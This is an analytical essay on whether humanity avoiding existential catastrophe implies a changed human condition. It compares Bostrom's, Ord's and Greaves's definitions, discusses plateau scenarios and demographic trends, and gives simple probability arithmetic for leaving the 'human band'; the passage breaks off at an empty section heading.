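# Does Avoiding Existential Catastrophe Leave the Human Condition Unchanged?

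## The question and its terms

*The Future of Humanity* (2009), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses "existential catastrophe" to mean the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. Most discussion of the subject is about how likely such a catastrophe is and how humanity might prevent one. This report asks whether life would go on much as it does now if humanity did prevent one. People would still grow up, work, retire and die at about the ages they do today, in a world of about today's size, but with somewhat better gadgets.

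That assumption can mean three different things, and each needs its own kind of support. It can be a logical claim that humanity could not avoid an existential catastrophe without keeping the human condition as it is, which anyone can check against the definitions. It can be a forecast that most of the futures in which humanity survives resemble the present, which depends on trends and on what might interrupt them. Or it can be a value judgement that the present condition is the thing worth saving, so that a humanity which survived by becoming very different would have lost much of what the effort was for. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another, for example by expecting enormous change and dreading it.

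### The human condition as a set of parameters

In literary use, "the human condition" tends to mean mortality, love, ambition and disappointment, and in that sense it may well have stayed the same since the Stone Age. Bostrom uses the phrase more plainly. By its "basic parameters" he means the size of the population, how long people live, how educated and rich they are, the nature of their work, medicine, communication and wars, and their effect on the natural environment. He allows that people can reasonably disagree about which features are fundamental. Still, we can measure most of these at least roughly, so we can ask whether they will change.

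Technology, on his account, does much of the work of changing them. He takes the word very broadly, to cover all the useful know-how that people can pass on through culture, so that language and double-entry bookkeeping count as technologies along with tractors. He then sorts possible futures by what happens to the level of technological development over time. His diagrams put time along the bottom and technological development up the side, with a "human condition" band in the middle, a pre-human zone below it and a posthuman zone above. The vertical axis does not measure value, and he warns readers that "up" is not necessarily better. (For the same reason he prefers "technological development" to "progress".)

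### Four families of scenarios

Bostrom groups the possible paths through this diagram into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity.

*Extinction* means annihilation within roughly the next hundred thousand years. He excludes from this family the possibility that Homo sapiens disappears by turning into one or more new forms of life, and takes it up later with the other transformations.

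*Recurrent collapse* means that global civilization falls, recovers and falls again, indefinitely, without ever leaving the human band. Nothing on that scale has happened before, since every known collapse has been local and other societies have carried on. This family of scenarios is also hard to construct, because whatever causes the collapses must defeat every advanced civilization that arises, even those with a realistic chance of countering an ordinary threat, yet never be strong enough to wipe out the species.

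*Plateau* means that development stops permanently somewhere inside the human band. He describes two ways this could happen. In one, technology stays at or close to its present level. He calls this the static view and thinks it implausible, because it implies that humanity has only just arrived at its final condition. In the other, capabilities grow well beyond today's, then level off before they fundamentally alter the human condition. This second trajectory avoids the odd coincidence of development stopping right now, but its defenders still have to explain why development would stop at that later level.

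*Posthumanity* means that civilization rises out of the band, whether through slow growth over a very long time or in an abrupt leap. People usually mean the abrupt leap when they talk about a technological "singularity".

The assumption under test concerns futures without extinction or collapse, which leaves plateau and posthumanity. "Life goes on much as now" describes only the static trajectory, which is one kind of plateau. People on a higher plateau might be many times richer than anyone today, live decades longer, and do very different work or none, without becoming posthuman. So to deny that survival means continuity, it is enough to show that survival probably brings transformative change, meaning change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution or larger. Neither of those revolutions made people posthuman, so there is no need to show that humanity will become posthuman.

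### What counts as posthuman

A condition is posthuman, in Bostrom's sense, if it has at least one of the following features:

- a population of more than 1 trillion persons;
- a life expectancy of more than 500 years;
- a large fraction of people with cognitive capacities over two standard deviations above today's human maximum;
- near-complete control over sensory input, for most people and most of the time;
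- psychological suffering among humans becoming a rare occurrence;
- any other change as large or as profound as one of these.

He concedes that the definition is vague and arbitrary, but excuses this on the grounds that the rest of his essay is at least as schematic. The 500-year threshold is indeed arbitrary, since 400 would serve as well. He also doesn't specify how large a "large fraction" is or how rare "rare" is, and the last item leaves the boundary to the reader's judgement. This matters little here, because the thresholds are so far from present conditions that a world which passed any of them would plainly have changed. It would matter more to someone estimating the probability of posthumanity itself.

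Since one feature is enough, a posthuman world could look familiar in most other respects. Eight billion people who live into their seventies in ordinary towns would qualify if misery had become rare among them. So would a trillion people with bodies and minds like those of people today. A life expectancy of 500 years would presumably require some intervention in how bodies age, but the definition does not require anyone to alter human biology. Bostrom explicitly aims to pick out a level of technological or economic development that would bring radical change, whether through biological enhancement or some other route.

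*Long-term future*, a topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, includes different "body types" among the marks of his posthuman era, but they are not on his list. By his criteria, a society that refused to modify bodies could still have left the human condition behind long ago, though a reader who relied on that page might conclude that the refusal had preserved it.

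### How recent the present condition is

The condition that would be permanent on the static view is very new. Human beings have lived on Earth for about 250,000 years, and for most of that time they were hunter-gatherers, as the anthropologist Michael Gurven notes in *Long Lives Helped Early Humans Thrive* (2025). Farming began roughly 10,000 years ago, so it covers about the last 4 percent of that span, and the period since 1800 covers less than a tenth of one percent. Bostrom makes the same point by scaling the Earth's history down to a single year, in which agriculture began a little over a minute before the year's end and the Industrial Revolution less than two seconds before it.

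| | Before farming | Around 1800 | Latest figures | Posthuman threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | about 4 million (range 1–10 million) | about 1 billion | 8.3 billion (2026, projected) | more than 1 trillion |
| Life expectancy at birth | about 30 years | under 30 years | 73.3 years (2023) | more than 500 years |

The early population figures are rough. Demographers' estimates collected by the US Census Bureau range from 1 to 10 million people for 10,000 BC and from 813 million to 1.125 billion for 1800. The single values in the table for those dates come from Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023). The current figure is a United Nations projection for this year, taken from *All countries* by INED, the French institute for demographic studies.

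Nobody recorded births and deaths before farming, so the earliest life expectancy figure comes from recently studied hunter-gatherers, who are an imperfect stand-in. The simulation study *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* gives an average of 30 years, citing work by Davison and Gurven, but groups vary considerably. Hadza women in Tanzania have a life expectancy at birth of 35.5 years, while *Alcohol consumption, life history and extinction risk among Raute hunter–gatherers from Nepal* reports 27.6 years for Raute women and 21.1 for Raute men. For 1800, Our World in Data's *Twice as long* gives a world average below 30 years and finds that probably no country exceeded 40. The World Health Organization's newest estimates, reported in Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026), put the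 world average at 73.3 years in 2023, just below the 73.4 reached before the COVID-19 pandemic.

Between the start of farming and 1800, the number of people grew about 250-fold, while the average length of life, as far as these estimates can show, did not grow at all. Almost all of the gain in life expectancy came in the last two centuries. In *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*, Gurven and Kaplan (2007) argue from mortality in small-scale societies around the world that *Homo sapiens* has an adaptive life span of 68 to 78 years. Many foragers grew old, but average life expectancy at birth was low because so many others died as infants and children. What has changed is that a larger share of people now survive into old age. Gurven and Kaplan write that survival rates as high as today's "almost surely had never occurred before in human history."

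The two measures look very different when compared with the posthuman thresholds. Population has grown about 2,000-fold since before farming, and a further 120-fold increase, which is proportionally smaller, would take it past a trillion. But current trends do not point towards a trillion. The annual growth rate peaked at 2.2 percent in the early 1960s and has since halved, and UN projections cited by Our World in Data show population peaking at 10.4 billion in 2086.

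Life expectancy has risen by a factor of about two and a half and would have to rise nearly sevenfold again to reach 500 years. The past gains came largely from preventing early deaths, so carrying them further would not get anyone to that age. Some measures of suffering have worsened. According to WHO estimates in Global Issues, the age-standardised rate of healthy life lost rose between 2019 and 2023 by about 20 percent for depressive disorders and nearly 45 percent for anxiety disorders.

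The figures are strong evidence against the present condition being humanity's normal state, but much weaker evidence that humanity is heading for a posthuman condition.

### When a changeless future was the normal belief

For most of history, people could reasonably expect material life to stay the same. According to Bostrom's summary, the economist Robert Heilbroner argued in *Visions of the Future* (1995) that human expectations of the worldly future have passed through exactly three phases.

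Until about 1700, with very few exceptions, people expected material, technological and economic conditions never to change. The rulers of the first stratified societies dreamt of triumph and feared ruin, but Heilbroner found no sign in their papyri and tablets that they expected the way most people lived to change, or even their own way of life. From the early eighteenth century until the second half of the twentieth, people in the industrialised world came to believe that science and reason could control the forces of nature, and they looked forward to the future. Mostly after the Second World War, in a shift that overlapped with this optimism, people became more ambivalent. They came to see the future as driven by impersonal forces, and as disruptive and dangerous as well as promising.

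Bostrom's explanation of the long first phase is persuasive, although he calls the thesis bold and exactly three phases for the entire species does sound too neat. Technology advanced so slowly that people could have detected the change only by comparing periods very far apart, and nobody had the archaeology or detailed records to do that. Population growth illustrates the pace. According to Our World in Data, the number of people grew by an average of 0.04 percent a year from 10,000 BC to 1700, or about 2.4 percent over a sixty-year life. A person who generalised from everything she and her grandparents had seen would have concluded, correctly for her own lifetime, that material life does not change.

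Some cultures believed that history moves in cycles. This idea is prominent in the dharmic religions, and the Maya and many ancient Greeks held versions of it. A cyclical view allows long periods of growth, provided that later decay cancels them. The modern scenario of recurrent collapse is similar. Bostrom rejects eternal recurrence because neither the universe nor the human species has existed long enough to go through all its possible states.

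The major religions also taught that the world had an ultimate destiny or would come to an end. Together with the belief that material life would not change, this teaching is close to the assumption this discussion began with, that the world either ends or carries on as before. Heilbroner does not draw that connection in Bostrom's summary, and it would be hard to prove that the modern assumption descends from the old one. But people no longer have the evidence that once made the old belief sensible. Since the Industrial Revolution, observant people in developed countries have been able to see technology change within their own lifetimes, so anyone who now expects material life to stay as it is needs some other reason to think the change will stop.

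## What definitions of existential catastrophe already imply

If human life stayed as it is permanently, that would itself be an existential catastrophe on the most-cited definition of the term. This follows from how Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, classifies the ways humanity could fail, so checking it doesn't require studying trends in technology or population.

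### Four classes of catastrophe

The sorting depends on one technical term. A civilization has reached *technological maturity* when its capabilities allow economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Bostrom presumes that such a civilization could settle space with self-replicating probes, modify human biology and build artificial minds. He then distinguishes four classes of existential catastrophe:

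- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilization might collapse and never recover, or it might follow one of two paths from his 2009 scheme, recurrent collapse or a plateau, which here means any lasting halt far below maturity.
- *Flawed realization*: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that yields only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can put this right afterwards. One example is a rich and capable world of machines that have replaced biological minds but lack consciousness, so that arguably nobody is there to enjoy the wealth.
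- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

If humanity never reaches technological maturity, it either dies out too soon or survives without getting there, and both are existential catastrophes. So a humanity that avoids every existential catastrophe reaches technological maturity. Today's technology is nowhere near that level, so a permanent halt at today's level would be an existential catastrophe. So would a much later halt that still fell far short of maturity. People who lived for 600 years would have passed one of the posthuman thresholds, but their world could still stagnate in this sense.

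The connection was even tighter in Bostrom's first paper on the subject, *Existential Risks* (2002). It defined a "crunch" as any future in which human life continues but humanity's potential to develop into posthumanity is permanently thwarted. One of his examples was the stable world state of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are mostly comfortable. By 2013 he had replaced posthumanity with technological maturity in the definition. This loosened the connection because, as a note to the later paper explains, a mature civilization need not deploy its technologies, so long as it could develop and deploy them quickly if it chose.

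Under Bostrom's definition, avoiding existential catastrophe rules out a permanent technological standstill, but it rules out a permanently unchanged way of life only if one adds a premise about what is worth having. Imagine people who could re-engineer their bodies and live for thousands of years, but who choose to live in ordinary towns and die at eighty. They have escaped permanent stagnation. Whether they have also escaped flawed realization depends on how much value they are giving up, and Bostrom accepts that classing a future as flawed requires a value judgement.

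The definition also sets no deadline. In discussing how soon humanity must start to make good use of the resources of space, Bostrom calls a delay of even several million years "brief". Someone who expects the next ten thousand years to look much like this century is therefore not contradicting anything in it. (The 2002 paper mentions one view that would set a deadline. If a desirable future has to include most of the people alive now, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later comes too late for them. He left that question open.)

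Bostrom draws a practical rule from the concept of existential catastrophe, which he calls *maxipok*: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and he allows that there are other moral ends. Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. No action removes all existential risk, so the worst case always includes existential catastrophe, and maximin would recommend enjoying the present as if catastrophe were certain. Every OK outcome includes technological maturity, so a person who follows maxipok is working towards a civilization vastly more capable than this one, though "OK" suggests a more modest aim.

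### Why "humanity" does not mean Homo sapiens

Avoiding existential catastrophe does not require the human species to survive. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He defines it this way because biologists draw species boundaries using criteria such as whether two organisms can interbreed, and nothing suggests that these boundaries match what people have reason to value. If humans evolved or modified themselves until they could no longer have children with anyone like us, this need not be a catastrophe in any sense, and it might be very desirable, depending on what they became.

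The philosopher Hilary Greaves comes to nearly the same view in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). She adds sentience to intelligence as a feature that matters, and argues that even replacing *Homo sapiens* with genetically enhanced successors or artificial intelligence need not be a catastrophe, provided that the successors have the properties that made humans special. Writers usually mean something this broad by "humanity", though a reader could easily miss it. The post *Existential risks are not just about humanity* suggests expanding one standard definition to make the broader meaning explicit.

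Bostrom goes further and says that permanently foreclosing any such transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". Whether it would depends on how the transformation is foreclosed. If people lost for ever the ability to alter human biology, their control over nature would presumably stay short of technological maturity, and they would have stagnated. If they kept the ability but banned its use for ever, they could still be technologically mature. The ban would then be a catastrophe only if it deprived them of most of the value they could otherwise have had, which its supporters would deny.

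### A comfortable billion years

Emile Torres, a philosopher who once promoted the concept of existential risk and later turned against it, challenges these definitions with a thought experiment. In *Is existential risk a useless category?*, Torres imagines that technology advances for one more decade after 2020. Medicine cures Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and heart disease, global life expectancy rises to 95, and the population settles at about 8 billion. Then progress stops for good, and these conditions last for a billion years, until the brightening Sun makes Earth uninhabitable. Trillions upon trillions of people live in that time, with more opportunities for self-actualization than anyone before them.

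This is a plateau far below technological maturity, so on Bostrom's classification it is an existential catastrophe. Eight billion people at a time, each living 95 years, comes to about 8 × 10¹⁶ lives over a billion years. That is about eight times Bostrom's most conservative figure for humanity's potential, 10¹⁶ lives, which assumes a billion people on Earth at a time and no space settlement. The plateau looks like a drastic loss only when compared with his larger estimates, such as 10³⁴ years of biological human life in the part of the universe that humanity could reach. The plateau's 8 × 10¹⁸ life-years are less than a thousandth of a trillionth of that. To call the plateau a catastrophe, one therefore has to think that humanity could have spread far beyond Earth and that the lives it would have created there matter a great deal.

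The verdict looks even stranger when compared with nuclear war. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit on a war that kills 99 percent of the world's population. If the survivors rebuilt civilization and eventually reached a good technological maturity, that war would not be an existential catastrophe, whereas the billion comfortable years would be. The category is therefore not a measure of how much the people living through an event would suffer. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a global disaster can be called endurable and still be very serious.

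In a long EA Forum discussion of Torres's paper, one commenter agreed that the plateau is not an existential catastrophe, and proposed keeping the term for events that cause humanity's welfare, or the quality of its moral values, to fall permanently far below present-day levels. The commenter would merely be "disappointed" by a plateau above today's level, provided that nothing permanently prevents humanity from leaving Earth, since that would make its eventual extinction inevitable. Another commenter disputed Torres's claim that, for longtermists who simply add up welfare, the difference in value between two of the paper's scenarios is negligible. This commenter wrote that the difference may be negligible compared with the gap between either scenario and utopia without being negligible in absolute terms.

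The condition about leaving Earth exposes a real weakness in Torres's example. After a billion years the planet is uninhabitable, and if technology never advanced, everybody is dead. Since humanity would have died out before reaching maturity, Bostrom could also class this ending as premature extinction. Even someone who cares only about extinction has to decide whether extinction after a billion years is premature.

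### Rival definitions

The simplest alternative is to count only extinction. Greaves first considers the extinction of the human species. She objects that humanity will die out eventually anyway, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so what matters is dying out prematurely. She also argues that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* through evolution into something else would not in itself be cause for concern. She therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. She rejects this as too narrow because it leaves out futures that seem about as bad, such as an oppressive world government that lasts forever and keeps most people in misery.

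In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves considers this essentially equivalent to Bostrom's definition, and for most purposes it is, but the two can disagree about a plateau that people choose for themselves, depending on what "potential" means. If every generation could restart technological progress but chose not to, humanity's potential would remain intact in the sense that the best possible future was still possible. Yet humanity would never reach technological maturity, so it would have stagnated permanently by the wording of Bostrom's second class.

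Greaves has separate reasons for rejecting that reading of "potential". Hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible, and a dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of being overthrown would still be an existential catastrophe, even though the best possible future has survived. She also considers defining potential as how well things would go if humanity took the best possible course from here on. This fails because many catastrophes, locked-in dictatorships among them, are catastrophes precisely because humanity will not take the best course. She ends up with expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. On the definition she prefers, an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it wipes out, for good, a large share of the value that humanity's future could be expected to hold. Leaving permanence aside, an event C qualifies if

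E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

Here V is the value of the future and p is the set of probabilities that the evidence supports. p_C is the same set adjusted to suppose that C happens, and p_X is the set adjusted to suppose that humanity goes immediately and painlessly extinct. She suggests that the fraction α could be 90 percent or 50 percent. The adjustment reflects what C would cause, which can differ from what C would be evidence of. For example, if a dictatorship is already secretly permanent, it is terrible news when everyone finds out, but the catastrophe happened earlier.

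Under this formula, two people can disagree about whether the same plateau is a catastrophe without either misusing the term. Suppose, crudely, that value is proportional to years of life. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to a future of 10³⁴ life-years, and expects nothing otherwise, puts the expected value at 10³² life-years. An event that fixed humanity on Torres's plateau would destroy practically all of that value. Someone else is certain that humans will never leave Earth and expects a population of 8 billion to last another hundred million years. For that person, the plateau is a tenfold gain. It would be closer to an "existential eucatastrophe", a term Greaves attributes to Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt for an event about as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

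A plateau may also not count as an event. The forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* observes that discussions usually focus on fairly discrete events that look catastrophic. A civilization that slowly stopped inventing things would not fit that description. Greaves raises the same doubt about space settlement: never achieving it is a non-event, so one could refuse to call it a catastrophe, though an event that made settlement much less likely could still be one.

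*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between human extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse, and permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it. People could survive and even prosper while disempowered, so daily life could continue much as before during a catastrophe. A civilization that stopped advancing but stayed comfortable, with people still running their own affairs, would not seem to fit any of the three categories. The paper defines extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. Read literally, that would include a transformation that left no biological humans behind, although the paper is about disasters involving AI and does not try to judge that case.

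| Does it count as an existential catastrophe? | Premature extinction without successors | Comfortable permanent plateau | Transformation into something no longer biologically human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction of *Homo sapiens* only | Yes | Not while it lasts | Yes, if no unaltered humans remain |
| Premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life from Earth | Yes | Not while it lasts | No |
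| Bostrom | Yes | Yes | Not in itself |
| Ord | Yes | Yes, unless people could still resume progress, when it depends on what "potential" means | Not in itself |
| Greaves | Yes, if the expected future was good | Depends on the probabilities and values used | Only if it loses most of the expected value |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Yes | Apparently not, if people keep their influence | Yes, read literally |

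All six definitions count extinction as an existential catastrophe, at least for anyone who expects the future to be good. They disagree about the plateau and the transformation, the two outcomes that bear on whether avoiding catastrophe preserves the present human condition.

### The charge of a hidden ideal

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the standard concept assumes a contested view of what a good future would be. They trace the field's founding ideas to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism (using technology to move beyond present human limits), total utilitarianism (judging outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare) and strong longtermism (giving priority to effects on the far future). This approach holds that a maximally developed technological future could have enormous value, largely because posthuman ways of living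 would be more fulfilling, and that failing to realise this value is itself an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp worry about building such assumptions into risk analyses that affect people who don't share them, and they want to separate the study of risk from its ethics. Beard and Torres (2024), in their history of the field, also find a techno-utopian outlook at its beginning, with later approaches drawing on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy.

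This seems right as a criticism of how the concept handles plateaus. Nobody on Torres's plateau dies early by present standards or lives under oppression. The loss consists of lives and achievements that never come to exist, and ranking it alongside the death of everyone requires a fairly specific moral theory. The case for treating extinction as a catastrophe is stronger, although Greaves notes that some people dispute even that, such as those who give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness.

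Bostrom concedes part of the objection in advance when he calls existential risk "in part an evaluative notion". He compares it to democracy, since a black hole is obviously not a democracy, but we cannot classify some borderline states without taking a stand on a normative question. He places the evaluative part in flawed realization and subsequent ruination, and says we can identify extinction and permanent stagnation by purely descriptive criteria. Those criteria are descriptive, but this doesn't answer the objection, because his reason for including permanent stagnation was evaluative. He argues that mature technology could produce astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, so losing the chance of it is on the face of it an enormous loss.

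He also denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition. A defender of the plateau could therefore call it an existential catastrophe and still deny that it is bad, though the word "catastrophe" makes this awkward to say.

Bostrom's better reply is an argument for keeping options open, which doesn't depend on the techno-utopian ideal being correct. People may be badly confused about what is valuable, and may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. If so, there is great value in preserving and improving humanity's ability to recognise what is good and steer towards it. Bostrom thinks this requires far better knowledge, judgement and global coordination, and far greater technological capabilities, all gained without corrupting people's values. An existential catastrophe would make this impossible, so people with very different ideals all have a reason to prevent one.

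This argument works well against a plateau that some regime enforces forever, since future people who discovered a good reason to change course could not act on it. It is much weaker against a plateau that each generation freely renews, because the option to change stays open and people keep declining it. The argument also favors change over stasis, since it requires far more technology and intelligence than anyone has now. But transformation can close options too. If everyone altered their minds irreversibly and later generations regretted it, they would have lost the option of returning to the present condition. Bostrom sees a danger of this kind. He imagines a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants, and points out that humanity could still choose one that looked ideal at the time but turned out to be dismally flawed.

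One could also keep the concept and drop the ideal. In the EA Forum discussion, a commenter complained that Torres's title is misleading because the paper attacks Bostrom's conception of existential risk rather than the broader idea. *Remarks about longtermism*, a reply to a later essay by Torres, similarly argues that much of the criticism is aimed at a brand of technological utopianism that some early longtermists overemphasised. Torres was not persuaded, and Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* restates the view that the utopian vision is central to the canonical concept. The forum proposal about welfare and moral values shows that a less utopian definition is possible, but that definition is also evaluative. Greaves knows of no purely descriptive definition in use except those that count only extinction. To separate risk from ethics as completely as Cremer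 and Kemp want, researchers would have to stop counting permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe or find a new, descriptive way to identify it.

### What a definition can settle

Bostrom's definition counts a permanent technological plateau as an existential catastrophe, so by definition humanity could not avoid every existential catastrophe and keep today's technology forever. This is a consequence of the definition, not a prediction that great change will come if humanity avoids catastrophe, because counting plateaus as catastrophes does not make them any less likely.

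Two forecasters can agree on the probability of every outcome and still give different figures for existential risk because they define catastrophe differently. Suppose both put the chance of extinction or unrecovered collapse at 20 percent, a comfortable permanent plateau at 30 percent, and a good technological maturity at 50 percent. The forecaster who doesn't count the plateau as a catastrophe puts the risk at 20 percent and adds that three in eight of the futures without catastrophe are plateaus. The one who follows Bostrom does count it, and so puts the risk at 50 percent and says that no future without catastrophe is a plateau.

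The definitions are easy to confuse in practice. Bostrom calls estimates of 10 to 20 percent for total existential risk this century fairly typical, and cites in support an informal poll of experts whose median answer was 19 percent. The poll asked about human extinction, which is only one of his four classes of existential risk.

So the definition cannot show how likely a plateau is, how soon change would come, or whether people would be right to regret it. It also doesn't help someone who hopes only that humanity will neither die out nor collapse. A permanent plateau is compatible with that hope, and only evidence about technology and society can show how likely it is.

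## Why an unchanged condition grows less likely with time

The main argument against expecting a plateau is Bostrom's observation that the longer the period, the less likely technological civilization is to stay inside the human band throughout. A century without transformative change is easy to imagine, but a million years without it would require that nothing carry humanity out of the band in any of those years.

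Bostrom states the argument most sharply for recurrent collapse. Suppose civilization keeps rising and falling within the band, and each cycle has some chance of breaking through to the posthuman level or ending in extinction. Then the pattern will eventually break with probability one, unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough. The same reasoning applies to plateaus, though Bostrom thinks they might be slightly more durable, because a civilization on a plateau can in principle stop changing altogether, for instance under a very stable political system that prefers the status quo, whereas one that keeps collapsing and recovering cannot.

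A condition can stay within a narrow band for a long time if something corrects deviations from it, as the body does to keep its temperature within a few degrees for eighty years. The argument therefore needs the further premise that nothing similar holds a civilization's technology in place, and most of the disagreement is about that premise.

### The argument as a formula

Let u be the chance, in any given year, that humanity leaves the band upward. Assume that u is the same every year, and that catastrophe is equally likely whether or not humanity has left. The chance of getting through one year without leaving is 1 − u, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − u) multiplied by itself T times. For small u this is very nearly

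exp(−uT)

Catastrophe drops out of the formula because, on these assumptions, it removes the same share of changed and unchanged worlds. So exp(−uT) is the chance that a humanity which has survived for T years has never left the band. (Bostrom allows that a posthuman civilization might later fall back into the human condition. The formula does not count that as staying.)

If u stays at 0.1 percent, the chance of still being in the band is about 99 percent after 10 years, 90 percent after 100 years, 37 percent after 1,000 years and 0.005 percent after 10,000 years. The average wait before leaving is 1,000 years. Bostrom uses the same arithmetic when he writes that a person who kept the mortality rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average.

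The 0.1 percent is only an illustration, and its exact value matters less than the assumption that u stays constant. If u instead starts at 0.1 percent and falls smoothly, halving every century, the yearly chances add up to only about 0.144 over all future time, so the chance of staying in the band forever is exp(−0.144), or about 87 percent. This is the exception Bostrom meant by "unless". But if u falls more slowly, to a half of its starting value after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three and so on, the yearly chances add up to infinity, and humanity is certain to eventually leave the band.

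| How the yearly chance behaves, starting at 0.1% | Still in the band after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
| Falls to a half, a third, a quarter... after successive centuries | 93% | 79% | 63% | 0% |
| Halves every century | 93% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

The middle row shows that "with probability one" can mean little in practice. Under that pattern, humanity is certain to leave the band eventually, but it would still have a 20 percent chance of being there after a billion years.

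Someone might be 90 percent confident that u is constant at 0.1 percent, but think there is a 10 percent chance that some lasting obstacle makes it zero. Their estimate of the chance of staying in the band would fall towards 10 percent over the first few thousand years and then level off. Over very long periods, the probability of an unchanged condition is roughly the probability that u falls quickly and stays low.

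### Long trends and foreseeable technologies

Bostrom offers two reasons to think that u is not already close to zero. One is that stasis would break with several long-established trends. World output per person rose by about 860 percent over the twentieth century. Bostrom quotes the historian of technology Vaclav Smil, who says the past six generations brought the fastest and most profound change in 5,000 years of recorded history. In a 2007 draft, Bostrom calculated that if the world economy kept growing as it had over the previous half century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100.

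Those multiples look somewhat high. They imply growth of more than 4 percent a year, while a shorter chapter that Bostrom published under the same title gives an average of about 3 percent for the preceding three decades. At 3 percent, the multiples would be about 3.6 and 16. But even a world 16 times richer would differ from the present in more than its technology.

Trends do end, as the slowdown in population growth shows. Current trends are therefore stronger evidence against the static view, which requires growth to stop now, than against a plateau that begins two centuries from now, when the trends might already have weakened for ordinary reasons.

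Bostrom's other reason is that people can already foresee particular technologies that would give humans important new capacities, such as control over the biochemistry of ageing, control over the brain circuits behind well-being, and machine intelligence. The engineer Eric Drexler calls the method behind such forecasts "theoretical applied science", which uses simulation and established physical law to study systems that nobody can yet build. An early example dates from 1714, when Emanuel Swedenborg correctly observed that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight, almost two centuries before anyone could act on the idea.

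Bostrom asks people who doubt that such technologies will arrive whether they doubt that the technologies are feasible at all or only that they will come soon. Someone may reasonably think that nobody will control ageing within 50 years, but the claim that nobody will do so within 10,000 years is much stronger. Most scepticism about grand technological predictions concerns their timing, so it doesn't support the view that the human condition will stay unchanged indefinitely.

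Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, similarly conclude that civilization will probably not stay on what they call a status quo trajectory over the long term, but will either die out or transform. They could be wrong, they say, if past upheavals are a poor guide to the future, if civilization is unusually good at absorbing shocks, or if radical breakthroughs and space travel prove hard to achieve. Only the last of these bears directly on whether a surviving humanity would change. They add that people living in the status quo may tend to overestimate how durable it is.

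### The Technological Completion Conjecture

Any specific forecast may be wrong, so Bostrom also proposes a general principle, the *Technological Completion Conjecture*. It states that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. How one pours determines where the sand piles up first, but the box eventually fills if one keeps pouring. Similarly, general advances eventually make even a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort succeeds.

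Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere.

The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that the conjecture, taken strictly, is false. Intelligent life has finite resources and time, while the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He finds this objection uninteresting, because what matters is whether an advanced civilization could obtain any significant capability it needed or wanted. His examples lend the conjecture some support. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew a few centuries before the helicopter, and by 1991 engineers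 had built most of the calculating machine Charles Babbage designed in the 1820s.

Examples of success are easier to collect, though, because technologies that nobody developed leave fewer traces. The Cosmos Institute's essay against technological inevitability points out that many societies had everything they needed for a technology but solved the problem in some other way. The Aztecs, for example, made no widespread use of the wheel. This is good evidence that a single society can leave a useful technology alone for a long time, but weaker evidence about the whole species over its whole future, since other societies were using wheels all along.

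A technology is harder to leave alone when many actors can pursue it independently. Sandberg cites the *unilateralist's curse*, which arises when any one of many actors can take a step that affects everyone. Even if they all mean well, their judgements will vary, and a mistaken step will be taken if just one of them misjudges it. If each of 100 independent groups has a 1 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent, and with 500 groups it is over 99 percent. Sandberg also finds that none of the technology bans he reviews has been completely effective. Some have held well, however, and he thinks the restrictions on human reproductive cloning have succeeded because hardly anyone wants it. Low demand could in principle keep a capability unavailable for a very long time, but demand for longer healthy lives or relief from misery is unlikely to be low.

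Even if the conjecture is true, the argument has two gaps. First, the conjecture applies only if development continues, so it has no force against someone who expects development to stop. Second, as with technological maturity, a civilization can obtain a capability without using it. Sandberg's reading widens this gap, because a civilization that could extend life but had never chosen to would still satisfy the conjecture. To conclude that the human condition would change, the argument needs a further premise about human choices, namely that at some point over thousands of years a substantial number of people would use the capabilities they had. That premise is plausible for technologies people badly want.

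### Why steady growth cannot last either

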